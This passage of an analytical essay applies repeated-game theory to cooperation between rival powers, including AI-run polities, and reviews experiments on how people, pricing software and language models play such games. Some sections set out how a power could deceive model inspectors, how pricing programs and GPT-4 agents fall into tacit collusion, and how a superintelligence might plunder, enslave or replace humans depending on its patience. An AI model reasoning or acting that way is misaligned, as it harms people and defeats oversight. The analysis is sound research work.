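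Match is a few lines long, so anyone can see what it will do. A modern AI system consists mostly of weights, and researchers cannot simply read them to learn what it will do. Kovarik and colleagues note that a language model's output also depends on its prompt and on the settings that control its random choices, so inspectors would need to know those too. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that bargaining between people and AI systems is especially likely to fail because AI systems are hard to measure and interpret. Rival powers that inspected each other's models could face the same difficulty.

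Even if inspectors fully understood a model, it might not be the one in control. A could show B one model and let another command its ships, or let officials overrule the model. Re-running a sample of decisions on trusted equipment, as in the proposals for checking AI treaties, could confirm that the inspected model had made them, but it would not reveal decisions that A made elsewhere.

A could also replace the model after the inspection. Program equilibrium assumes that each side's program is final, but a polity that adopts a new model every year would need some way to bind itself. Without one, the powers would again be in a repeated game, and the response lag would be the time B needs to notice the replacement and react. Inspection would still help if it kept that lag short. With a lag of one week, a power that discounts at 5% a year would comply even if T were about 2,080.

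### When commitment makes conflict more likely

Rivals that can bind themselves to keep promises may also be able to bind themselves to carry out threats. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) of the Center on Long-Term Risk built on Fearon's work on war to examine why capable AI systems might fight when every side would prefer some other outcome. The main causes they identify include private information, an inability to commit to peace, and miscoordination, in which each side commits itself before it knows what the other has committed to.

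More openness does not always solve the problem of private information. In simple cases, the strongest side proves its strength because this makes others give in. The next strongest then does the same, and eventually silence is a sign of weakness. But a side may stay silent if proving its strength would also reveal a secret weapon or a fatal flaw. Clifton and colleagues suggest that each side could let a copy of its AI system examine a copy of the other's. The copies would report back only what the two sides need to reach a bargain. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, by DiGiovanni and Clifton, develops the theory of such exchanges, where a player reveals information on condition that the other accepts a particular agreement.

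If the powers could agree on who would win a war, they could simulate it instead of fighting. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example of two countries, A and B, disputing a territory they cannot divide. Suppose the territory is worth 100 points, A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 points by fighting. War is worth 50 points to A and 30 to B, while a lottery with the same odds is worth 60 and 40. But a shared simulator helps only if each side can commit to honouring the result if it loses.

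The ability to commit can increase the damage from threats. Suppose A threatens to destroy something worth 10 points to B unless B hands over 4, and A would lose 5 by carrying out the threat. If A cannot commit, B knows A would gain nothing by following through, so B refuses and A has no reason to make the threat. Now suppose A can hand the decision to a program that is certain to carry out the threat if the rival refuses, and that 90% of rivals would then give in. A gains 3.1 points on average, so it makes the threat. One time in ten, the rival refuses and the two sides together lose 15 points. Clifton and colleagues say their centre's internal modelling supports this concern, but they did not present the models there.

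Two binding demands can also clash. Suppose A's and B's programs are each set to demand 60% of a resource and to fight for it. Each side may reasonably have expected the other to settle for less. Each also has a motive to commit first, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws out the steering wheel. Clifton notes that transparency could either discourage or encourage such commitments. Close monitoring might reveal a dangerous commitment before it is complete, but committing first is useful only if the other side can see the commitment.

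Programs could include a fallback for such clashes, such as a second round of bargaining when their first demands are incompatible. Another proposal gives an AI system a "surrogate goal", so that it treats a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, like a threat against what its owners value. A rival would then lose nothing by making the harmless threat instead, and carrying it out would do little damage.

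Clifton and colleagues are most worried about the period before AI systems can do any of this well. If the ability to start a destructive war arrives before the ability to examine a rival's AI system, early AGIs may be little better than people at resolving disputes. A power might also have to delay its projects to build a system that others could inspect, and would be reluctant to if the delay let a rival gain a decisive lead.

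## What happens between a patient power and an impatient one?

An AI-run polity that hardly discounted the future might have to deal with a human government worried about its next election. Whether an agreement on equal terms lasted would depend on the less patient power, but the patient one could give it more reason to show restraint by offering it better terms.

### Paying for restraint

Suppose two powers share a surplus of 1 point a year. Either can seize the whole surplus once, but doing so ends cooperation. As with the shared harvest, a power complies if its share is at least 1 − δ. If A's δ is 0.99 and B's is 0.4, A needs only 1% and B needs 60%, so a deal is possible, with 39% left to bargain over. If both had a δ of 0.4, they would need 120% between them, so no deal could hold.

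The two minimum shares add up to no more than the surplus whenever the average of the two discount factors is at least 0.5. In *Collusion among asymmetric firms*, Harrington (1989) studied firms that have different discount factors and bargain over prices and market shares. When every firm's discount factor is above 0.5, they split the market equally, since half is enough for each. In *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms*, Obara and Zincenko (2017) proved that n firms selling identical goods can collude only if their average discount factor is at least (n − 1)/n. Below that level, the firms compete in every period, even if they can vary their market shares over time.

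The same rule applies to the original payoff table if the powers can compensate each other. With a δ of 0.4, B would break an agreement that gave each side 3 points a year, but it would keep one that gave B 3.4 and A 2.6. A would then get more than twice what it would get if both took.

The next table shows how much of the surplus each power needs at different response lags if A discounts at 0.1% a year and B at 5%.

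| Response lag | Least A needs | Least B needs | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.1% | 5% | 95% |
| 10 years | 1% | 39% | 60% |
| 30 years | 3% | 78% | 19% |
| 60 years | 6% | 95% | nothing |

If two powers both discount the future at 5% a year, the longest tolerable lag is 14 years. Replacing one of them with a power that discounts at 0.1% raises that limit to about 58 years, but at a lag that long the patient power gives the impatient one 94% of the surplus.

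A patient power can make such concessions only if there is something to divide. An agreement not to build a weapon produces nothing to divide each year, so the patient power would have to offer trade, technology or money instead. It would also have to spread these out over time, because the impatient one would have less reason to comply once it had received them all.

### More now for one, more later for the other

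Powers that differ in patience can also gain by taking turns, with the impatient one going first. A point that arrives in 20 years is worth 0.98 points today to a power that discounts at 0.1% a year, but only 0.37 to one that discounts at 5%. Suppose that in the original game B, the impatient power, takes for the first 20 years while A, the patient one, holds back, and that they then swap roles permanently. At their own discount rates, this is worth as much as a steady 3.2 points a year to B and 4.9 to A. Both would prefer it to mutual restraint, which gives them 3 points each a year, even though their combined total can't exceed 6 points in any year.

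In *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, Lehrer and Pauzner (1999) showed that when one player is more patient than the other, trading earlier payoffs for later ones usually expands the range of payoffs the two can reach. Fujishige and Chen (2013) found that this range generally keeps growing as the game gets longer, because the players have more ways to arrange the trade.

B will break its promise after 20 years. By then it has had all its benefits and faces 0 points a year for ever, when it could secure at least 1 by taking. Making both powers more patient would not help, because 0 a year for ever is worse than 1 a year for ever at any discount rate. Lehrer and Pauzner found that many mutually beneficial trades fail for this reason. A plan can last only if each player's average payoff exceeds its minmax payoff from every later date onward, not just from the start.

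The powers could fix the plan by asking less of B later. After B's 20 years of taking, they could switch to the public lottery described earlier, which gives B an average of 1.2 points a year, just enough to keep it in the agreement. The whole plan is worth as much as a steady 3.6 points a year to B and 4.1 to A, so both still do better than under equal restraint. This plan would not suit powers that wanted the resources left alone, but they could make a similar trade in something else, such as aid now for influence later.

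Chen and Takahashi (2012), in *A folk theorem for repeated games with unequal discounting*, extended the theory to any number of players. Differences in patience can make punishment easier. In an example from Fudenberg and Maskin, three players have identical payoffs, so they cannot punish one without punishing all three. If their discount factors differ, the same stream of payoffs is worth a different amount to each, so rewards can be timed to favor the punishers over the culprit. Guéron, Lamadon and Thomas showed in 2011 that different discount factors restore the folk theorem in this example.

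*Characterizing the limit set of perfect and public equilibrium payoffs* (Sugaya, 2015) proved a folk theorem for unequal discounting with noisy public signals. The signals must meet the same conditions as when everyone is equally patient. The theorem keeps the ratio of the players' discount rates fixed while both rates fall towards zero, so it applies when A is always, say, fifty times as patient as B but B is also very patient. It does not cover cases where B stays impatient.

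Dasgupta and Ghosh (2019), in *Repeated Games Without Public Randomization*, worked out strategies that sustain such trades. Play starts with a limited phase of unusually profitable trading and then settles permanently into an ordinary bargain. If someone deviates in the first phase, the others punish the deviation and then resume the trade where it stopped. The strategies reward the punishers only in the second phase, so that the rewards do not disrupt the original trade.

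### Do people make these trades?

*Coordination with Differential Time Preferences* (Agranov, Kim and Yariv, 2023) tested the idea with 204 participants at Princeton. In each round, two players could coordinate on either of two outcomes. One gave the first player 6 points and the second player 1, and the other reversed these payoffs. If they didn't coordinate, both got nothing. Each player had a separate chance of remaining in the game after each round, which served as that player's discount factor. The two could chat before the game started.

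When one player had a 90% chance of continuing and the other 30%, 93% of pairs gave the 6 points to the impatient player for the first two or three rounds and to the patient player from then on. Switching after two rounds would have maximised their combined payoff, but most pairs agreed on three. When both players had a 90% chance, 91% of pairs took turns.

Even a small difference in patience helped the players agree. When both had a 30% chance of continuing, each badly wanted to go first, and a tenth of their conversations ended without agreement. When one player's chance was 40% instead, over 99% of conversations ended in agreement, usually to let the less patient player go first.

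The experiment shows that people understand the trade and find it easy to agree on. It provides little evidence about whether the impatient side would keep the agreement when tempted to break it, because the game never offered that temptation. A player whose partner insisted on the 6 points could only choose between 1 point and nothing, so accepting the smaller share was the best reply in every round.

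When there is a temptation to break an agreement, the impatient side has to keep a substantial share. Liu (2024), in *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors*, describes a cartel in which impatient firms start with the largest market share and gradually cede it to patient ones. Obara and Zincenko found that in the long run the most patient and the most impatient firm tend to dominate the market. Suppose three powers have discount factors of 0.99, 0.9 and 0.4, and the two less patient ones receive the smallest shares they will accept. The most impatient then keeps 60% and the middle one 10%, leaving 30% for the most patient.

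### Which side gets the better terms?

Impatience is usually a handicap in bargaining. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two players take turns proposing how to divide something, and each rejection delays the deal by one period. Whoever proposes has to offer the other only as much as it could get by waiting for its own turn. Let x be A's share when A proposes and y be B's share when B proposes. Then 1 − x = δ_B·y and 1 − y = δ_A·x, which gives

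**x = (1 − δ_B)/(1 − δ_A·δ_B).**

When two powers bargain with one offer a year, a power that discounts the future at 0.1% a year gets 98% of the surplus against one that discounts it at 5%, because it loses less by waiting.

However, Rubinstein's bargainers have to keep any deal they make, whereas sovereign powers can break theirs, and B would break one that gave it only 2%. To keep B in the deal, A has to offer it at least 5% if A would take a year to respond to a breach, and 39% if it would take ten years. A's patience can win it the rest, but does not reduce the minimum it has to offer B.

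In *Rewarding Impatience* (2004), Lisa Blaydes used a simple version of Fearon's two-phase model to argue that impatience can strengthen a bargaining position. She applied this to the Organization of Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), whose members restrict oil production to keep prices high. The more impatient members tended to receive better production offers once their impatience passed a certain threshold.

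This evidence is weak. Goodrich (2006), in *A Comment on 'Rewarding Impatience'*, corrected computer-related errors in the analysis and added controls for fixed differences between countries. Blaydes (2006) replied in *'Rewarding Impatience' Revisited*. Such a pattern also has a simpler explanation. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC's challenge*, OPEC members drew up eight criteria in 1986 for a fair division of production, including population, external debt and dependence on oil exports. A populous, indebted country would deserve a larger share under those criteria, and it would probably also be impatient for revenue.

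Saudi Arabia had huge oil reserves and a small population, so it had good reason to care about future prices. It cut its output from about 10 million barrels a day in 1980 to under 4 million in 1985, while other OPEC members exceeded their quotas. It then gave up and raised production, and the price roughly halved. Patience made the concessions worthwhile for a while, but the other members eventually took so much of the market that Saudi Arabia had little left to protect by holding back.

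Patience can also make a power more vulnerable to threats. *Evolution of Impatience* points out that threats of later retaliation can force a patient player into large concessions, while an impatient one does not care enough to give in. If A faced a credible threat of losing 0.1 points a year for ever, it would be worth giving up as much as 100 points today to avoid it at a discount rate of 0.1%, but only 2 points at 5%. An impatient power may find it hard to make such a threat credible, though, because it would be reluctant to accept the losses from carrying it out for long.

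Because patience affects the terms, both powers may misrepresent how patient they are. If impatient powers get larger shares, a patient one gains by seeming short-sighted. *Faking patience with tacit collusion* describes the opposite motive in a market where the temptation to cheat varies. A mildly patient firm would cooperate in ordinary periods but cheat when the temptation is strong. It may pretend to be fully patient so that its rival keeps cooperating when cheating is most profitable. Rivals anticipate this, so a strong belief in each other's patience can delay or prevent collusion.

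### A reputation for retaliating

A patient power also has an advantage over short-lived opponents. Suppose B elects a new government every four years, and each government cares only about its own term. Each would take some of A's resources unless it thought A was at least 50% likely to retaliate. If A retaliates, it loses everything it would otherwise have gained during that term, so an ordinary A might prefer not to. But B's governments think there is a 1% chance that A is committed to retaliating no matter what it loses.

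If A retaliates every time, B's governments soon stop challenging it. Each government challenges A only if it thinks retaliation is less than 50% likely, so each time A retaliates, the estimated chance that A is committed at least doubles. After six challenges, that chance has risen from 1% to at least 64%, and no later government challenges A. At worst, A loses its gains for the first 24 years. This is 2.4% of the value of its future if it discounts at 0.1% a year, but 70% if it discounts at 5%.

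Fudenberg and Levine's 1989 result about the patient seller applies to any sufficiently patient player that faces a series of short-lived opponents. Such a player can do almost as well as if it could publicly commit to its best strategy, provided the opponents think it might already be committed to that strategy.

The result is much weaker if B's leaders also care about the distant future, because they may accept losses now to find out whether A will eventually give in. Suppose B loses 5 points if a challenge fails and gains 2 points a year forever if it succeeds. If B discounts at 5%, it should challenge whenever it sees more than an 11% chance of success. If it discounts at 0.1%, a chance of 0.25% is enough. By the same reasoning as before, A might have to retaliate 39 times against the first kind of opponent and about 1,840 times against the second. Two equally patient powers could therefore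 spend most of the future they care about testing each other.

A long-lived opponent may also fear that giving in will lead to worse demands later. Klaus Schmidt showed in 1993 that reputation still works against such an opponent if A is sufficiently more patient than B and the strategy A is known for holds B to its minmax payoff. A reputation for fair cooperation does not meet the second condition, since it gives B more than its minmax.

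### A superintelligence facing humans

In all these cases, the impatient side could retaliate or withdraw if it got too little. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, considers the case where one side is too strong for the other to punish. In the paper's example, an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI system far more capable than any human, wants zinc to make paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. Humans own the zinc, and the ASI can buy it or steal it.

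Thompson starts with an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that a human government can still punish. The ASI trades honestly if the government would rather punish a theft than put up with it. If punishing the theft would harm the government more than the theft itself, the government puts up with it, so the ASI steals.

The next ASI is too strong to punish, but it has rivals. Each dominates its own area, and humans can move between them. If the local ASI steals everything, humans take their future production elsewhere. If it only skims, they stay. Let S be what the ASI gets in the year it plunders, s what it gets each year afterwards, and T what it gets each year by taking a limited amount. It limits itself if

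**δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).**

This is the grim-trigger threshold in different notation. The stronger side holds back because plunder would shrink its later income, so only its own patience matters. If plunder yields 10 points this year and 1 a year afterwards, while limited taking yields 4 every year, the threshold discount factor is 0.67. With yearly periods, any ASI that discounts at less than about 41% a year chooses limited taking.

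Restraint also depends on patience if a single ASI rules everyone and nobody can leave. People who have lost everything have little means or reason to produce more, so a patient ruler taxes its subjects instead of taking everything. Thompson borrows this argument from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure autocrat has an "encompassing interest" in his subjects' output. It gives the ruler a reason to protect only their productivity. Thompson accepts that the ASI might enslave people, and suggests that it would then give them food, healthcare and education as far as these raised output.

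In the last case, the ASI has one chance to steal from humans and no continuing interest in them. Humans can respond by producing only enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing worth stealing. An ASI that wants more has to pay in advance for goods that do not yet exist. If trade is worth 4 points to the ASI and ignoring humans is worth 2, it will pay in advance as long as it values later delivery at least half as much as immediate delivery. Thompson adapts this argument from work by the economist Peter Leeson on how people in precolonial west central Africa traded with bandits.

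These conclusions depend on several assumptions. Moving to a rival helps only if the rival takes less, and a rival might plunder the newcomers too. Thompson also treats humanity as a single player, but withholding output requires billions of people to live at subsistence level together, even though some could gain by making a separate deal. The assumed payoffs also differ between models. In the models with repeated taking, the ASI gets more from people it has already plundered than from fair trade. The credit model works only if fair trade yields more, because otherwise the ASI would rob people living at subsistence.

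The most important assumption is that humans stay worth keeping. Thompson defends it with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. An ASI might use its computing power for interstellar engineering and leave zinc mining to people. But comparative advantage does not guarantee that people produce more than the land and energy they use could produce otherwise. Horses did not become worse at pulling carts when tractors and lorries arrived, yet the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 3 million in 1960.

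If an ASI can replace humans, patience can make it more dangerous to them rather than less. Suppose that the ASI can still collect 4 points a year by taxing humans or seize 10 points at once, but that after seizing everything it can now spend 50 points on machines that use the same land and energy to yield 5 points a year for ever. Replacing humans then brings in 1 extra point a year for a net initial cost of 40. An ASI that discounts at 5% a year values the extra income at 20 points, so it keeps taxing. One that discounts at 0.1% values it at 1,000, so it replaces everyone. With these numbers, humans are safe only from an ASI that discounts at more than 2.5% a year.

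Thompson briefly considers an ASI that needs nothing humans produce. It would have little reason to steal their goods, but it might still harm them, for example through pollution. Thompson suggests that humans could pay it to stop. Payment would work only if humans still owned something the ASI wanted and could not take by force.

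## How do people and current AI models play repeated games?

Economists cannot change how much a government cares about the future, but in a laboratory they can set the chance that a game continues, which works like a discount factor. They can keep the temptation to defect fixed, vary the chance of continuing, and see whether cooperation appears at the predicted thresholds. More recently, researchers have tested pricing software and language models in similar ways.

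### Random and known endings

In 2005 Pedro Dal Bó published an experiment with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In some sessions, a random draw after each round decided whether the game went on. In others, the players knew the number of rounds in advance, and Dal Bó matched that number to the average length of a random game. No two players met twice, so nobody could carry a grudge from one game into the next. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, copied this design for language models and reported the human rates of cooperation for comparison:

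| Average number of rounds | Chance of another round | Cooperation, random ending | Cooperation, known ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 27% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 38% | 21% |

Players cooperated more when another round was more likely. In the longest games, knowing which round would be last cut cooperation by almost half. When players knew that there would be four rounds, cooperation fell from 35% in the first to 11% in the last. They evidently anticipated the last round, but not all of them reasoned backward from it to the first, since that reasoning would have led them never to cooperate.

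In Dal Bó's games, a 0.75 chance of another round was above both the basic threshold and the stricter, risk-based one, yet most choices were still defections. In 2011 he and Guillaume Fréchette looked for the conditions under which people cooperate more. They set T at 50, P at 25 and S at 12, and tested three values of R and two continuation probabilities. The next table shows how confident a player in each version must be that its partner will follow grim trigger, rather than always defect, before cooperation is the better bet.

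| R | Chance of another round 0.5 | Chance of another round 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | cooperation never pays | 81% |
| 40 | 72% | 27% |
| 48 | 38% | 16% |

The students played many games in a row and learned as they went. Cooperation became very common only where players needed a belief of just 16%, and fairly common where they needed 27%. Where they needed more than 70%, cooperation stayed low even though it was an equilibrium.

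Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2018 survey pooled the data from experiments of this kind and confirmed the pattern. People cooperate more when cooperation is an equilibrium, but they cooperate at high rates only when it is still worthwhile for someone who seriously doubts their partner. The basic threshold therefore predicts fairly well where restraint will fail. The stricter one better predicts where it will succeed, but just passing it is not enough.

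This suggests that two powers would want a wide margin. A power that discounts at 5% has a wide margin when the response lag is a year, because it needs to believe there is only a 3% chance that the other will cooperate, which is lower than in any version the students faced. With a ten-year lag it needs about 48%, and the students mostly failed to cooperate under similar conditions. But unlike powers, the students could not talk to each other first.

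### Playing with errors

According to the survey, most people in these experiments used one of three simple strategies: always defect, grim trigger or tit for tat. Grim trigger and tit for tat work badly if players sometimes defect by accident. Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber tested this in 2012 with games that had a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round. In the version with the most errors, a computer reversed one choice in eight. Two players using grim trigger would have had only a 12% chance of getting through eight rounds without an accidental defection.

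Where cooperation was an equilibrium, successful players were lenient, meaning they did not retaliate for a first defection. Many were also forgiving and tried to return to cooperation after a punishment. Leniency risks little when a single violation gains a rival 2 points, but it would be reckless if T were 201.

In 2019 Masaki Aoyagi, V. Bhaskar and Fréchette compared games in which players saw each other's actions exactly, saw the same noisy signal, or each saw a private noisy signal. Players cooperated in all three, and their strategies were more lenient when the signals were noisy. These results are more encouraging than the theory of private signals, perhaps because real players are rarely certain that their partner is complying, so they still learn something from a bad signal.

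### Software that learns to punish price cuts

Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) studied programs that set prices for competing sellers. The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each kept a table estimating the long-run profit from every price it could charge, given the prices that all the sellers had charged in the previous period. It usually charged the price with the highest estimate, occasionally tried another at random, and then moved its estimate towards

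profit this period + δ × best estimate for next period.

Nobody instructed the programs to collude, and they could communicate only through their prices. Still, with two sellers and a δ of 0.95, they earned about 85% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made. When Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and over the next several periods both prices rose back to their earlier levels. The forced cut usually lost money overall for the program that made it. The programs had learned to punish briefly and harshly and then resume cooperating, without being given the theory.

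Patience mattered, as the theory predicts. When Calvano and colleagues lowered δ far enough, most of the extra profit disappeared. Adding sellers reduced the extra profit less sharply, to about 64% of the cartel's with three sellers and 56% with four. People collude much less in similar markets, and groups of four hardly ever do.

In 2021 Timo Klein found that Q-learning could also lead to high prices when sellers took turns setting them, but other economists have questioned how much such results show. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn, or more than a thousand years at one price a day. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices came out close to competitive levels if the programs also calculated what they would have earned from prices they had not charged. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin showed that prices can stay high because programs experiment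 too little, not because the threat of retaliation deters price cuts. Arnoud den Boer and colleagues examined how the original algorithm works and saw no immediate reason for alarm.

Some evidence comes from real markets. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. In places with two stations, profit margins did not change when only one appeared to adopt the software, but rose by 28% when both did. The researchers had to infer adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour and could not see what the software had learned.

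Rival powers could not spend a thousand years practising against each other, but they could train AI systems in simulations. The powers would then depend on the simulations having the right payoffs and response lag, because a program learns to punish only the violations that occur in its training.

Sellers can also let a language model set prices, which needs no such training. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported in 2024 that pairs of GPT-4 agents soon charged more than competitive prices, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected the size of the markup.

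### Telling a language model how long the game may last

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, entered language models in tournaments against ten classic strategies, including tit for tat and grim trigger. They used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and told the models how likely each match was to end after every round. The two more advanced models cooperated at these rates:

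| Chance that the match ends | Equivalent δ | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

The first two rows pass both thresholds. In the third, defecting against a grim-trigger partner is worth 5.3 points and cooperating only 4, so defection is the better choice in theory. Google's Gemini defected, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated. In one explanation, GPT-4o mini mentioned the 75% chance that the match would end but chose to cooperate to build trust. Successful players multiplied between the phases of each tournament. In the 75% tournament, GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase, and Gemini finished with 16 of the 24 places.

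An older pair, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo, showed a milder version of the same contrast. When the chance of ending rose from 10% to 25%, Gemini's cooperation rate fell from 63% to 47%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's stayed near 80%. However, Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and GPT-4o mini made just 194 decisions in the 75% tournament before it was eliminated.

Zheng and colleagues gave six models the same choices as Dal Bó's students. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet.

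| Chance of another round | People | Average of six models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 33% | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 38% | 100% | 48% | 2% |
| 0.75 | 38% | 38% | 99% | 37% | 1% |

The models' average matches the human figure in the last row only by coincidence, because it combines a model that almost always cooperated with others that almost never did. None of the six models' cooperation rose steadily by nearly as much as people's did. The wording also mattered more than the incentives. A game with no chance of a second round is the same as a game of exactly one round, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated in every game described the first way and in only 37.5% described the second way.

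A model's rate of cooperation also depends on its opponent. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, avoided this by asking models what they would do after each possible outcome of the previous round, 50 times per outcome. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3, again with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. When told only that there would be several rounds, all five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation, and four always cooperated in the first round.

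Pal and colleagues then stated the chance that the game would end after each round, varying it from 1% to 50%. As this chance rose, Gemini and GPT-5 became less cooperative after at least some outcomes. Claude and Llama did not change. Llama played grim trigger throughout, which is an equilibrium at every probability tested, though only just at 50%.

Claude's strategy was less safe. It defected after being exploited but cooperated after every other outcome, including mutual defection. A rival that always defected would therefore get 5 points and 1 point in alternate rounds. With a discount factor of δ, that is worth (5 + δ)/(1 − δ²), compared with (3 + 3δ)/(1 − δ²) for steady cooperation, so a rival gains by exploiting Claude whenever δ is below 1. If the game has a 10% chance of ending after each round, the gain is only about 1 point in 30. Claude's strategy still won 12 of 15 tournaments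 against the other four models' strategies and a copy of itself, because those strategies rarely exploited it.

### Changing partners, contracts and mediators

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, among them Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. When the models played a social dilemma only once, they nearly always defected. The exception was the older GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Tewolde and colleagues then compared several ways of supporting cooperation, on a scale from 0% if everyone defects to 100% if everyone cooperates:

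| Arrangement | Average result |
|---|---|
| A single round | 7% |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 59% |
| New partners, with records of their past play | 32% |
| New partners, with fuller records | 23% |
| A mediator that players can let choose for them | 70% |
| Binding contracts with payments between players | 80% |

The two most successful arrangements need someone to carry out the mediator's plan or enforce the contract. Two sovereign powers have no one to do this, but repetition does not require it. Repetition also did much better, reaching 99%, in a simulation where users gradually switched to the highest-scoring models. Fuller records did not help, although the margins of error are too wide to show that they did harm.

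Tewolde and colleagues found that changing the continuation probability between 0.7 and 0.9 made no difference to cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models may have ignored the number, but this is a weak test because even 0.7 is above both the basic threshold for cooperation (0.5 with these payoffs) and the stricter one (0.67). Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournament with a 75% chance of ending after each round was a harder test because its continuation probability, 0.25, was well below both thresholds.

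Small models don't seem to distinguish between fixed and changing partners the way people do. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with people from an earlier experiment. The people cooperated in 56% of rounds with a fixed partner and 29% when partners kept changing. Falcon, Gemma and Qwen cooperated at least 87% of the time in both settings, while Llama and Phi cooperated more when their partners changed.

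### One model and the next

The largest comparison is *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* by Affonso (2026), which covers 25 models from seven developers. Most games had a known length of ten rounds. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Models from the same company also differed from one generation to the next. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated 50% of the time and GPT-5 mini 6%. Cooperation among Google's models rose, from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. Shifts this large would increase the risk that a polity's next model abandons its commitments.

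The rankings need some caution. The 16 mostly smaller models played one another, with five trials of each pairing, whereas the nine strongest played only fixed programs such as tit for tat, with one trial each. A model that reciprocates will look more cooperative if its opponents cooperate more, so comparisons between the two groups are unreliable. The changes from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini and from one Gemini Flash to the next are more reliable, because all those models were in the first group. Affonso's trial counts for the two groups also add up to about 6,000 more than the stated total.

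Models differ in how they treat a known ending. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time through the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 started at nearly 100% and still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10% to 20% for people. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake. Its decline could be a response to opponents' defections rather than to the ending, because it cooperated 93% of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 4.5% after a defection. At those rates, it would cooperate 57% of the time in any round if about 59% of its opponents had just cooperated.

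Pal and colleagues also ran games of exactly ten rounds, in which their five models played one another. GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game and never earlier, while the other four cooperated to the end. None of the five reasoned back from the last round to the first, so an agreement with a fixed expiry date might last longer between such models than the theory predicts, though a model like GPT-5 would still defect in the final year.

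### What the answers depend on

The models were trained on text about these games. Pal and colleagues called the options L and R and never mentioned a prisoner's dilemma, but the payoffs they used, 5, 3, 1 and 0, appear in many textbooks. Tewolde and colleagues found that models did better in the prisoner's dilemma than in less familiar games, and suspected that this might be because it is simple or appears often in the training text. Payne and Alloui-Cros reply that a model could not learn from any text the right move against an unknown opponent in a match of random length. That is true of individual moves, but memorising tit for tat would be enough for a model to do well.

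Adding one sentence to the prompt can greatly change how models play. Pal and colleagues' original prompt already told each model that its reward was the total number of points it collected. When they added "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o switched to defecting almost always. Asking the models to think about fair outcomes made all five cooperative and forgiving. Differences in prompt wording may also explain why Claude models defected in Tewolde and colleagues' single-round games but often cooperated in the last round of Affonso's games, even though no later rounds followed in either case. Tewolde and colleagues instructed every model to maximise its own points, while Affonso's published sample prompt contains no such instruction.

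Sensitivity to wording varies between models too. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) found that rewording a bluffing game raised GPT-4o mini's rate of bluffing from 8% to at least 65% but left Claude Haiku's near 59%. The paper also corrects mistakes in its first version. A limit on answer length had caused some models to return nothing, and the software had silently replaced those blanks with fixed moves, which invalidated the published profile of one model, Kimi K2. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had also judged cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma as if the models knew there would be 15 rounds, which they hadn't been told. Other studies may contain similar errors that nobody has looked for.

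The stakes also differ from those in Dal Bó's laboratory, where students earned more money for scoring more points. A language model gets nothing for its points, and nothing happens to it if the game stops. The Q-learning programs had no stake in the outcome either, but their discount factor was part of their learning rule, so lowering it changed what they did. A prompt that states a 75% chance of another round only gives a language model information, which it may ignore or use to work out what a player who cared about points would do, as Gemini seems to have done.

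These experiments therefore test how well models act on a goal that someone else has just given them. An AI system that ran a polity would have goals from its training and from whoever instructed it, and it might pursue them for decades. If it wanted the resources beyond Earth for some purpose of its own, its conduct in a ten-round game for imaginary points would be weak evidence of whether it would leave those resources alone. Even the newest models in these studies, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, already have successors, and Affonso's results give little reason to expect the successors to play the same way.
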